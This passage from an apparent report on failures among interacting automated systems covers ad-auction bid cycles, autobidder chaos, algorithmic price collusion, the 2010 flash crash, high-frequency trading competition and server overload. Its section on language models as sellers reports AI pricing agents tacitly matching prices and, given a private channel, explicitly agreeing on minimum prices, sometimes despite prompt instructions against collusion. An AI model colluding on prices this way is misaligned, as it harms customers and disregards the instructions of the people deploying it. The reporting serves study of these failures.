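To estimate the loss, Edelman and Ostrovsky calculated what Overture would have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which charges each advertiser for the value the others lose because it takes part. Revenue would have been about 7% higher for keywords with an average of at least ten bidders, but about a third lower across all keywords. An advertiser with few rivals takes little value from others, so the alternative auction would charge it little whether or not bids were cycling. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that cycles did more damage in crowded markets. Edelman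 and Ostrovsky treated each advertiser's highest bid of the week as its true valuation, which probably understates what the alternative auction would have earned.

### Changing what the winner pays

Search engines later moved to rules based on the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the next-highest bid. B can now bid $0.80 and pay $0.60. Cutting its bid to $0.61 would save B nothing, so it has no reason to make the cut that let A back in.

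The new rule works less well when a page has several places for advertisements. An advertiser might prefer a cheap second place to an expensive first one, and the advertiser in second place can raise the leader's price at almost no cost to itself by bidding just below the leader. In 2005, after the change, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top link for ten keywords on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes for 12 days. The top link lasted a median of 14 minutes on both sites. On Yahoo, two websites about mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, replaced each other as the top link every 7 to 21 minutes.

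The overall median makes the auctions look less stable than they were, because a keyword whose top link keeps changing contributes many more short intervals than a stable one. Seven of the ten keywords on Yahoo had medians above 90 minutes, and one had the same advertiser on top throughout. The researchers could see rankings but not bids, so they couldn't rule out technical causes for some of the changes.

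### Programs that pursue a target

Most large advertising platforms now offer autobidding, as *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) describes. The advertiser sets a goal, such as getting as many purchases as possible within a budget or for at most $2 each, and a program chooses the bids. It estimates what each click is worth and multiplies every estimate by the same number, the bid multiplier, to get its bids. The program raises the multiplier when it is getting more value for money than its target requires and lowers it when it is getting less.

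An autobidder will overpay for some advertisements if others were cheap. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a program that bids exactly what each advertisement is worth pays 7 for two advertisements worth 8 in total. If it bids a sixth more on everything, it also wins a third advertisement, paying 8 for something worth 7. It has then spent 15 on advertisements worth 15, which just meets its target.

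Because of this willingness to overpay, advertisements can go to bidders that value them less. Suppose A values one advertisement at $10 and another at $1, while B values the first at $1 and the second at $10. If each wins the one it values more, the total value is $20. If A instead uses a multiplier of 11, it bids $110 and $11. B bids its true values of $1 and $10, so A wins both and pays B's bids, which total $11, exactly what the advertisements are worth to A. B would have to pay $11 to win the advertisement it values at $10, so it doesn't outbid A. The total value is $11, or 55% of the maximum, and this share approaches 50% as the larger valuation grows.

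Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved in 2019 that once autobidders in a second-price auction have settled on their bids, the total value is at least half of the best possible. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) restates this result as a "price of anarchy" of 2. Two bidders are enough to bring the loss close to half, and adding more can't push it past half. Later proofs extend the guarantee to some autobidders that never settle.

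### Cycles among three bidders, and chaos with one

Paes Leme and colleagues at Google proved that two autobidders always settle if their multipliers stay within bounds, but three may not. Suppose A's bids set the price that B pays for its favourite advertisement, B's set the price for C, and C's set the price for A. If A raises its multiplier, B pays more and has to lower its own. C then pays less and can raise its multiplier, so A pays more and has to lower its multiplier again. The same steps then repeat with each change in the opposite direction, and the bids keep cycling.

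In a ring of four, A's raise ends up lowering A's own price, which reinforces the raise. Two of the bidders settle at high multipliers and two at low ones. In the simulations, rings with an odd number of bidders cycled and rings with an even number settled. Adding a fourth bidder to a ring of three could therefore end the cycle, and adding a fifth could start a new one. No scaling exponent can describe this, because the result depends on who competes with whom. Nine bidders arranged in three linked rings produced bids that never exactly repeated.

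An advertiser might not notice the bids cycling, because each program still meets its target on average, just as the roads in the traffic model carried a normal amount of traffic over a month.

These autobidders settle in any market if winners pay their own bids, even though the same rule caused Overture's cycles. Overture's bidders wanted to pay as little as possible for a given place, so they kept looking for a lower bid. These autobidders are built to get as much value as their targets allow. Under this rule, any multiplier above 1 breaks the target, so every multiplier moves to 1 and stays there. Paes Leme and colleagues point out that scaling all bids by one number may not be the best strategy under this rule, so a more sophisticated program could behave differently.

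Autobidders can also become chaotic, like the learning players in games with random payoffs. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, designed markets whose bids imitate an electronic circuit known for chaotic behaviour. They also found chaos in much simpler cases. With two bidders whose tastes mirror each other and who start with the same multiplier m, the next multiplier in one example is

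m × e^(η(2 − m))

where η is the size of each adjustment. If η is below 1, the multiplier settles at 2. At about 1.1 it can alternate between 1 and 3, and above about 1.6 it can become chaotic. A single autobidder can behave chaotically too, if it faces minimum prices set by the seller and adjusts in large enough steps. That instability isn't an interaction failure at all, since there is no other agent.

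Chaotic bids don't always waste value. In the two-bidder example, total value and average revenue were the same as when the bids settled, although both could be lower with one bidder. Keeping the multiplier at 1 or above replaced the chaos in the two-bidder example with a simple alternation.

These results come from mathematics and simulation, with fixed valuations and a fixed set of bidders. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how instability in live advertising auctions varies with the number of autobidders. The closest recent evidence, *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (2026), examines Timeboost, an auction where traders bid for faster execution on a blockchain. After traders adopted a resale service called Kairos, the number of bids per round suggested little change in competition, but the gap between the winning bid and the price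 paid widened, a sign of weaker competition. The number of bids in a live auction can therefore be a poor measure of how strongly the bidders affect one another.

### Why more sellers should mean lower prices

Programs that set prices can harm customers by settling at a high price. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Each seller could win customers by undercutting the others, but it holds back because the others would cut their prices in response.

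The incentive to undercut grows with the number of sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market where each unit costs 1 to supply. With four sellers, each earns 0.08 a round at the competitive price of 1.33, and 0.20 at 2.05, the price a monopoly that owned all four would charge. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 in that round.

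Under that market's demand formula, the most profitable cut from the monopoly price raises a seller's profit for one round by about 22% with two sellers and 77% with four. If rivals responded by charging the competitive price forever, a seller with one rival would gain from cutting only if it valued each round's profit at less than 39% of the previous round's. With four sellers, the threshold is 56%, so more patient sellers would also gain from cutting.

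In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello tested pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how profitable each price is after each combination of recent prices. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, the programs averaged 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. If one program cut its price, the others lowered theirs for a while, which reduced the first program's profit, and then raised them again.

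Some of this decline came from poorer learning. With four sellers instead of two, each program's table of possibilities grew from 3,375 entries to more than 750,000, but the programs experimented no more than before. With more experimentation, the profit gain for three sellers rose from 64% to about 75%. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), which used another learning method, found a smaller drop, from about 30% with two sellers to 25% with three.

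The Q-learning sellers needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and what they learned worked mainly with the rival they had trained against. When Calvano and colleagues paired them with new rivals, the profit gain fell to about 20%, although it recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. Coordination should therefore be harder when sellers come and go than when the same few stay in the market. When one seller entered and left at random, the profit gain fell below 60%.

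### Language models as sellers

Language models need far less time. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of one DeepSeek model set prices in markets with two to five sellers. They ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run.

| Sellers | Q-learning: average profit gain | Language models: price above competitive level | Language models: average rounds to settle |
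|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 64% | 36% | 208 |
| 4 | 56% | 11% | 542 |
| 5 | – | 3% | Never settled |

Adding a third seller raised prices, and only adding a fourth and fifth brought them down. The sellers' written reasoning treated matching one another at $2.00 as acceptable in the three-seller market, but included concerns about being undercut in the five-seller market. Percentages like these can also understate the benefit of extra sellers, because the competitive price itself falls as sellers are added. In Lee's market, it falls from 1.47 with two sellers to 1.33 with four.

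The choice of model can matter as much as the number of sellers. Lee kept the number at four and gave the sellers cheap models from four companies, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. When all four used the same model, Claude sellers had a profit gain of 79%, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers had no gain because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Someone measuring collusion by profit would therefore mistake this for competition, even though customers paid more than a monopoly would have charged.

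Mixing models didn't reliably help either. Markets that included Gemini had higher profit gains than expected from the single-model markets, because Gemini started with the highest prices and its rivals followed. Although Gemini did the most to raise prices, the Claude and DeepSeek sellers gained more by staying a few cents cheaper. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop any market from settling.

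In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, a difference in model size affected prices less than a difference in the type of algorithm. Pairing a large model with a smaller one from the same family left prices 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as with two large ones. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, prices never settled at a high level and stayed only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. The language model kept its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning program didn't respond.

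*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes pricing games with larger groups of three to eight agents. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When they had no direct communication, they still used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

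Anthropic counts both the private agreements and the matched prices as collusion. The agreements clearly were, but matched prices alone are weaker evidence, because sellers with identical costs may also charge identical prices when they compete hard. Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost the matched prices were, or how the results differed between three agents and eight. The experiment shows that more than two agents can coordinate on prices, but not whether coordination weakens as groups grow.

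Telling agents to compete may not solve the problem. Keppo and colleagues found that explicitly telling GPT-5-mini sellers not to collude changed their behavior. But Lee describes another experiment in which pairs of sellers chose quantities instead of prices. There, banning collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, while an outside enforcement system did.

### The number of sellers and the share that are automated

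Pricing software spread among German petrol stations from about 2017, but many stations continued without it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this to study what happens when only some sellers automate. Germany requires stations to report their prices, but no public record shows which stations use the software, so the researchers inferred this from sudden changes in pricing behaviour.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) used four signs to detect automated pricing at fuel stations: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as automated if at least two of these changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, mostly in the summer of 2017, when pricing software became widely available. Because stations that automated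 might have had rising margins anyway, they estimated the effect of automation on margins using how widely each station's brand had adopted the software.

Automation raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them automated. Estimates of the increase vary between accounts of the research. In the 2020 working paper, Assad reported no change in two-station markets when one station automated and a 28% increase when both did. Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40% in markets with two or three stations, and MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30% in its announcement of a talk by Ershov.

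After both stations automated their pricing, each was more likely to cut its price immediately when its rival did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A station that expects an instant response has little to gain from a cut. This fits tacit collusion, although both the use of the software and the reason for its effect are inferred from prices.

Each row below adds one automated seller, but the effects differ:

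| Change | Sellers | Share automated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two petrol stations automates | 2 | 0% to 50% | No change in margins |
| The second station automates too | 2 | 50% to 100% | Margins rise |
| A third program joins two others | 2 to 3 | 100% | Q-learning profit gain falls, language models' prices rise |
| A fourth program joins three others | 3 to 4 | 100% | Both fall |

A count of pricing programs therefore can't show whether customers are better or worse off. Prices may rise if the count grows because existing sellers are automating, but will more often fall if it grows because new sellers are entering. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), a theoretical study of markets where some sellers set prices by hand, also concludes that high prices are harder to sustain with more competitors.

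Partial automation can be harmful. Lee cites research by Brown and MacKay which found that prices rose for all sellers when only some had faster pricing technology. The German data can't show whether rival stations used the same software. If they did, the supplier could pass information between them, and a town with many stations might have only one program setting its prices. Clark and Ershov recommended that competition authorities survey petrol stations about which software they use.

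## High-frequency trading and sudden price crashes

The price of a share or a futures contract comes from the orders of thousands of traders, many of them programs that can change an order in milliseconds. If enough of these programs stop buying at once, an ordinary sale can make the price fall sharply within seconds.

### How an order book runs out of buyers

An exchange lists unfilled orders in an order book. Each buy order states the highest price its owner will pay, and each sell order states the lowest price its owner will accept. The spread is the gap between the highest buy price and the lowest sell price, and the depth is the amount waiting at each price. A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much.

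The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Its price moves in steps of 0.25 index points, called ticks, and in early May 2010 orders for about 500 contracts were usually waiting at the best price. Suppose the price is 1,100, with 500 buy orders for one contract each at that price and at every tick below it. Someone who sells 1,000 contracts at once fills all the orders at the two highest prices, so the last contract sells one tick lower, a drop of about 0.02%. If there are only five buy orders at each price, the same sale fills the orders at 200 prices, and the last contract sells 49.75 points lower, a drop of 4.5%.

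High-frequency traders supply much of a market's depth. These firms use very fast programs to trade for their own profit, hold each position briefly and usually try to end the day holding almost nothing. Many are market makers, which offer to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it, and earn the difference.

To limit their risk, the programs hold only a small number of contracts. When a large seller arrives, they buy at first. As they approach their limits, they sell what they have bought, often to another high-frequency trader that will soon need to sell too. The contracts change hands many times, but few leave the group. Once the programs reach their limits, they offer lower prices or stop buying. They tend to do this at about the same time because they have all been taking on contracts from the same sale.

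### The crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and then largely recovered in about half an hour. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points in minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), two US regulators, published a joint report that autumn. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) later examined every trade in E-mini S&P 500 futures that day and on the three days before, using records that identified the accounts on both sides. The paper and the joint report aren't independent, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors and the regulators drew on an early version of their analysis.

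At 2:32 PM Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell about 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then traded contracts among themselves and raised the volume to 30,000 a minute, the program would sell about 2,700, even if no new investor wanted to buy.

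The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute. At the average volume of the previous three days, it would have sold only about 530 a minute under the same rule, and the whole order would have taken well over two hours.

High-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the early sales. Arbitrage traders, who profit from price differences between markets, bought cheap E-minis and sold shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. Then the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. According to the regulators, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

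By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the E-mini's price steadied and soon began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the drop.

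Kirilenko and colleagues sorted the accounts by how each had traded on the three earlier days. They classed an account as an intermediary if it bought and sold all day but held little. They called the 16 busiest intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest market makers.

| E-mini accounts | High-frequency traders | Market makers |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts trading, average for May 3–5 | 15 | 189 |
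| Accounts trading, May 6 | 16 | 179 |
| Share of volume, May 3–5 | 34% | 10% |
| Share of volume, May 6 | 29% | 9% |
| Largest combined position, in contracts | About 4,000 | About 1,500 |

On the day of the crash, the sale was unusually large compared with what the existing traders would hold, but no new high-frequency trading account appeared. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, or 8% of the 75,000 on sale. Twice as many high-frequency traders with the same limits might have held another 4,000. But they might also have traded more with one another, which would have made the selling program sell faster.

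The high-frequency traders kept trading, although their share of volume fell. Total volume more than doubled, so they traded about 77% more contracts than on an average day earlier that week. Other traders, many of them probably arbitrage traders with offsetting positions in shares, bought most of what the intermediaries couldn't hold.

Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether the intermediaries behaved differently as prices fell. On the earlier days, high-frequency traders as a group bought about 32 contracts in any second for each tick the price rose, while market makers sold about 14. During the fall, the market makers' pattern changed, but the high-frequency traders' showed no clear change. The test is crude, because price movements and past positions explained only about 2% of the second-by-second changes in high-frequency traders' holdings. Even an unchanged pattern isn't especially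 reassuring, since a group that buys as prices rise also tends to sell as they fall.

### The dispute over what started it

The regulators' report put the large selling program at the start of the chain of events. Waddell & Reed, the fund company behind the program, objected that its trades made up only about 1% of the day's volume, as FOW reported. That percentage understates the sale's importance, because much of the volume came from intermediaries buying and reselling the same contracts. During the fall, investors building up short positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors building up long positions bought. The program's sales of 35,000 contracts were enough to account for that entire gap.

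But the company kept selling until about 2:51, well after the low point. It sold the remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising. The size of the sale can't explain the crash by itself. The number of buyers waiting when the orders arrived also mattered.

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that the crash had "no one culprit". Traders had been nervous all day about economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were already struggling to find buyers. Easley and colleagues found that E-mini trading had looked abnormal for hours before the crash.

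Researchers also disagreed about how the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never placed orders designed to trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. They also suggested that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and the largest S&P 500 fund may have broken down, which would have kept buyers in one market from supporting prices in the other.

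In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. His orders made it look as if more traders wanted to sell, but this doesn't show how far the price would have fallen without them.

Researchers agree more widely that high-frequency traders didn't start the crash. In an earlier version of their paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders did not trigger it but worsened the price swings by how they responded to the selling. The 2017 version is more cautious and mainly reports that the traders' pattern of trading didn't change.

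### When a second high-frequency firm arrives

A single crash can't show what happens as more high-frequency firms enter a market, but in theory the second firm could do harm through a practice called sniping. When news changes the value of a share, a market maker's old offers are briefly out of date, and a fast rival can trade at the old price before the market maker cancels them. If n equally fast firms react to the news, one trying to cancel and the others to snipe, the market maker loses the race (n − 1)/n of the time, which is never with one firm, 50% with two and 90% with ten. Market makers widen their spreads to cover these losses, so the second firm may do more damage than the tenth, which raises the share of lost races by only about one percentage point.

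Breckenfelder (2019), in *Competition among High-Frequency Traders, and Market Quality*, tested this with 30 large Swedish companies between June 2009 and January 2010. High-frequency trading had only recently reached Stockholm, and almost all trading in these shares happened on one exchange. The study used 228 short periods in which a share went from one high-frequency firm to two or more, or the reverse. It compared these shares with others that had only one such firm on the same days.

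With two or more firms, spreads were about 5% wider. The market was also shallower, as orders that the book couldn't completely fill rose from about 32% to 36% of other traders' volume. Five-minute volatility rose by 9%, and the squared range between a day's highest and lowest prices rose by 14%. Day-to-day volatility did not change significantly, probably because these firms rarely hold positions overnight.

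The firms also traded differently when they had competition. By one measure, speculative trades grew from 29% to 41% of their volume. These were trades that followed a recent price movement which then reversed. In about 70% of five-minute periods, competing firms were all buying or all selling.

Firms choose which shares to trade and when, so they might arrive when a share becomes volatile and leave when it calms down. That would produce the same results even if competition had no effect. Breckenfelder found no sign that volatility or liquidity was already changing before a firm arrived, but that doesn't rule out firms reacting to news on the same day.

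A rule change on October 26, 2009 helps with this problem, because the firms didn't choose its timing. It reduced the tick size for most of the shares, which made them cheaper to trade at high speed. In one group, high-frequency trading grew from about 8% to 16% of the total but no additional firms began to compete. In another group, where the tick became smaller still relative to the share price, new firms entered and the share of high-frequency trading reached about 24%. The difference between the groups gives an estimate of the effect of competition:

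| Measure | Competition, from entries and exits | Competition, from the rule change | More high-frequency trading without new competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price movement per krona traded | +18% | +15% | No clear change |
| Price movement per krona of net buying | +23% | +21% | −17% |
| Five-minute volatility | +9% | +15% | Lower |

More high-frequency trading thus seems to have helped when the number of firms stayed the same, but adding firms seems to have done harm. Shares that gained both trading and firms showed both effects, which nearly cancelled out for the price movement caused by net buying. *How does competition among high-frequency traders affect market liquidity?* (Breckenfelder, 2020) describes these as two opposing channels.

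Some of the effect that Breckenfelder attributes to competition may come from extra trading or finer prices. In the group where firms entered, high-frequency trading tripled instead of doubling, and the tick size was smaller relative to the price.

*The Competitive Landscape of High-Frequency Trading Firms* (Boehmer, Li and Saar, 2017) reports contrasting evidence from Canada, where Brogaard and Garriott studied high-frequency firms entering and leaving a trading platform called Alpha. Liquidity improved when a firm entered and worsened when one left, especially if only one or two such firms were trading a stock. New firms took business from existing ones but also raised the total proportion of high-frequency trading, and each successive entry had a smaller effect.

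Breckenfelder objects that Alpha handled only 7% to 18% of trading in those shares, so a firm that seemed to enter the market might already have been active elsewhere. The Canadian researchers also had to infer which accounts belonged to high-frequency firms, and Alpha was growing and upgrading its servers at the time. These are good reasons to prefer the Swedish data for counting firms, but that study covers 30 shares over eight months and mostly compares one firm with two or more. Neither study can show what happens when the number of firms goes from 20 to 40.

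### How alike the firms' strategies are

Two firms that do different things may hardly compete. Instead of looking at entries and exits, Boehmer and colleagues looked directly for firms that placed, cancelled and executed orders in the same shares at the same times. Their data covered 31 high-frequency firms on every Canadian exchange over 30 days in 2010 and 2011, which were the ten best days for the market, the ten worst and ten in between.

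Of the 31 high-frequency firms, 14 followed one or more of three common strategies. These 14 accounted for 79% of the group's trading volume and 96% of its messages to the exchanges, so the count of 31 overstates how many firms were important. The researchers interpreted the strategies as making markets, exploiting price differences between exchanges, and betting on the direction of the price over short periods. These labels are tentative, because the firms keep their methods secret.

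Most shares were less volatile over short periods when the market-making firms behaved more similarly, although one might expect firms that act alike to push prices further in the same direction. Boehmer and colleagues suggest that closer competition makes prices reflect news faster and reduces what market makers can charge. The link is only a correlation, and Breckenfelder notes that it could partly reflect a higher volume of high-frequency trading. Boehmer and colleagues also warn that their result describes normal conditions and may not hold during a breakdown such as the one in May 2010.

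The studies therefore conflict less directly than they first seem to. Similar market makers compete to offer better prices, whereas firms that snipe compete to trade against out-of-date offers. An extra firm could narrow the spread if it mostly makes markets, or widen it if it mostly snipes.

### Price spikes too fast for people

Sudden price moves also occur on a much smaller scale. Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for moves that ended within 1.5 seconds. They counted cases where a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%. They found 18,520, or roughly 14 per trading day across the whole market.

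Price moves lasting less than about a second were much more common than the pattern of slower moves would suggest. People can rarely react to a price change that quickly, so Johnson and colleagues concluded that these moves came from programs reacting to one another. In their model, many programs choose from a small set of strategies, so large groups often make the same trade at once.

However, one order can produce the same pattern. In the order book example, a single sale of 1,000 contracts pushed the price through 200 ticks without any other program reacting. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) traced most of the sudden moves it examined to a type of order that lets a trader sweep through several prices on one exchange without waiting for the other exchanges. US shares trade on many exchanges, so the order book on any one of them can be thin even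 when plenty of buyers are waiting elsewhere.

These moves happened too fast for people to intervene, but they weren't necessarily interaction failures. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing who placed each order, and Johnson and colleagues had only prices. They also didn't know how many programs were trading, so their count can't show how such failures grow with the number of programs.

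### Who keeps buying in an extreme move

Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues had better data for this question, from the Nasdaq exchange, which labelled trades by high-frequency firms. They studied short intervals with unusually large price changes. According to Boehmer and colleagues' summary of the paper's 2017 version, high-frequency firms as a group supplied more liquidity than they used during these intervals. On average they bought from people selling in a hurry, which may have softened the fall.

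*High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, the version published in 2018, adds the exception that high-frequency firms used more liquidity than they supplied when several shares had extreme moves at the same time. A firm can absorb an unusual sale in one share while its other positions stay small, but simultaneous falls use up its limits on many shares at once. An average over thousands of single-share moves would therefore be a poor guide to May 6, 2010, when hundreds of securities fell together.

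Extra trading firms could absorb many small, isolated shocks and so reduce the number of sudden price moves. But if they all reach their limits on the same day, the rare large crash could be just as bad as before.

### Trading pauses and price bands

A pause gives traders time to place new orders before anyone can trade again. On May 6, the exchange's software stopped all trades in the E-mini for five seconds when it detected that a chain of automatic sell orders was about to move the price by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. Traders could still submit, change and cancel orders during the pause. An auction then set a new starting price, as at the beginning of the day.

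The E-mini's recovery after a five-second pause in trading is the best-known evidence that pauses help. The evidence is stronger because the large selling program was still running, and selling faster, when the price began to rise. But this is only one case, and nobody knows what would have happened without the pause. The pause also covered only one market, and many shares that had no pause of their own kept falling.

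Later that month, the SEC announced that the exchanges had proposed a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 whose price moved by more than 10% in five minutes. Under this rule, a share could still trade at an absurd price before the pause began. In 2013 the exchanges began to replace the pauses with price bands, which block trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies, the band is normally 5% either side of that average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

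Trading pauses in many separate securities can interfere with one another. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds on August 24, 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Arbitrage traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its shares, but they can't do this reliably when trading in the fund or some of its shares has stopped. The price bands that triggered the pauses prevented trades at the most extreme prices but may have kept some prices out of line for longer.

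Traders may also rush to sell before a pause stops them from selling. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused the whole stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. The thresholds were close together, so anyone still holding shares after the first pause had a strong reason to sell at once. Share prices were already falling for other reasons, so the episode doesn't prove that the rule caused the rush.

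How long a pause lasts and how many markets it covers therefore matter as much as having one. Programs may need only a few seconds to put orders back in the book, but people need longer to find the cause of a fall. Pausing one market can help if the problem is there, but it may push selling into markets that stay open. Kirilenko and colleagues note that sudden swings also hit the market for US government debt on October 15, 2014, and suggest that such events may be a lasting feature of automated markets.

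### A fault in one firm's program

The collapse of Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, had a different kind of cause from the 2010 crash, though the two often appear together in accounts of automated trading. On August 1, 2012, Knight began using new software to send customers' orders to the exchanges. According to the SEC, a technician had failed to copy the new software to one of eight servers. Knight had reused a signal for the new software, and on that server the signal switched on an old, unused function.

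The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had earlier moved the code that counted completed trades, so the server kept sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million and within days needed outside investors to rescue it.

Other programs profited from Knight's mistake by trading with it, and their responses probably affected the size of its loss. But they didn't cause the faulty server to keep sending orders. It would have done so in a market full of human traders, and testing Knight's software by itself could have found the fault. The same kind of test on the 2010 selling program could have confirmed that it followed its 9% rule without revealing how other traders' activity would speed it up.

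Even if trading firms' programs never reacted to one another, more firms would mean more chances for a fault like Knight's, just as more networks mean more chances for a routing leak.

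## Competition for limited capacity, and the effect of similar agents

In the crash of May 2010, high-frequency traders ran out of capacity to buy more contracts at about the same time. Agents can also make one another fail without trading or communicating, by using up a limited resource they share, such as a server's processing time. Engineers call this competition contention. It tends to be worst when agents behave alike, because they then need the same resource at the same time.

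### How retries make an overload worse

An overloaded server rejects some requests, and most programs try again. Each retry uses capacity the server needs for other requests.

Suppose a server can do 100 units of work a second. Completing a request takes one unit, and rejecting one takes a tenth of a unit. Agents send 110 new requests a second and retry each rejected request a second later.

| Second | Requests received, including retries | Requests completed |
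|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 99 |
| 6 | 179 | 91 |
| 11 | 297 | 78 |
| 16 | 496 | 56 |
| 21 | 833 | 19 |
| 23 | 1,025 | 0 |

By second 23 the server does nothing but reject requests, although new demand has never been more than 10% above capacity. If agents sent 110 new requests a second for six seconds and then dropped to 90, the server would catch up. If they dropped to 90 after seven seconds instead, it never would, because rejecting the retries would already take too much work. The backlog of server leases in Amazon's October 2025 outage grew in a similar way.

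The scheduler *HiveMind* grew out of a small case of contention. In April 2026, its developers started 11 coding agents at once through a single Anthropic account. Three failed with connection errors after each had used about 45,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The developers say that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the failures, but they don't report testing this.

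In a simulation of the incident, limiting the number of simultaneous requests still left 82% of the agents failing. Retries helped most, because the scheduler spaced them out. It doubled the wait after each failure and added a random delay, so that agents rejected at the same time wouldn't all retry at once. Without the scheduler, the simulated agents gave up at their first unrecoverable error. The test therefore compares spaced-out retries with giving up, and doesn't measure the harm that rapid retries can do.

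### The universal scalability law

Output can also rise and then fall gradually as agents are added, as it did for the robots that obstructed one another. Performance engineers often describe this with the universal scalability law, which Neil Gunther developed in the 1990s. If one agent completes one unit of work in a given time, N agents complete

N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

Here a is the share of the work that only one agent can do at a time while the others queue, and b is the extra work needed to keep any two agents consistent, for example by having them check each other's changes. The total extra work grows with the number of pairs.

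| Agents | Output with queueing only (a = 0.05, b = 0) | Output with pairwise costs too (a = 0.05, b = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| 200 | 18.3 | 3.9 |

Queueing alone puts a ceiling of 1/a on output, which is 20 in this example. With pairwise costs, output peaks when N is

√((1 − a)/b)

or about 31 agents, and 100 agents complete slightly less than 10. If the pairwise cost were four times as high, the best number would fall by half, to about 15.

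The law describes useful work and doesn't count failures. Applying it also requires measuring a and b first, which is hard with a small group. With ten agents, pairwise overhead reduces output by only 6%, so a trial of that size could easily miss the peak in output that comes with more agents. In this formula, removing agents always restores the earlier output, whereas the server in the retry example stays stuck.

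### AI crawlers on public websites

AI companies use crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages, to collect text and images for their models. The bandwidth used to download images and other media from Wikimedia's sites grew by 50% after January 2024, according to EMARKETER's *Web crawlers are draining Wikipedia's resources and infrastructure capacity*. In a statement reprinted in The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, the Wikimedia Foundation attributed the growth largely to programs that collect images for AI models.

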